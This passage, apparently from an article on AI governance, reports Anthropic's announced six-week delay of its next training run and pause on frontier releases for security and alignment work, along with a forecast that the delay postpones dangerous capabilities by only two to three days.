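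### One company's delay

Caps as broad as Aguirre wants would require government action, but a company can limit itself. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. The company has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research.

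Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026). Their median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. A small effect is plausible when rivals keep training and Anthropic's own researchers keep looking for better algorithms. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix weaknesses in its security. To postpone dangerous capabilities for longer, a limit would have to bind Anthropic's competitors as well.
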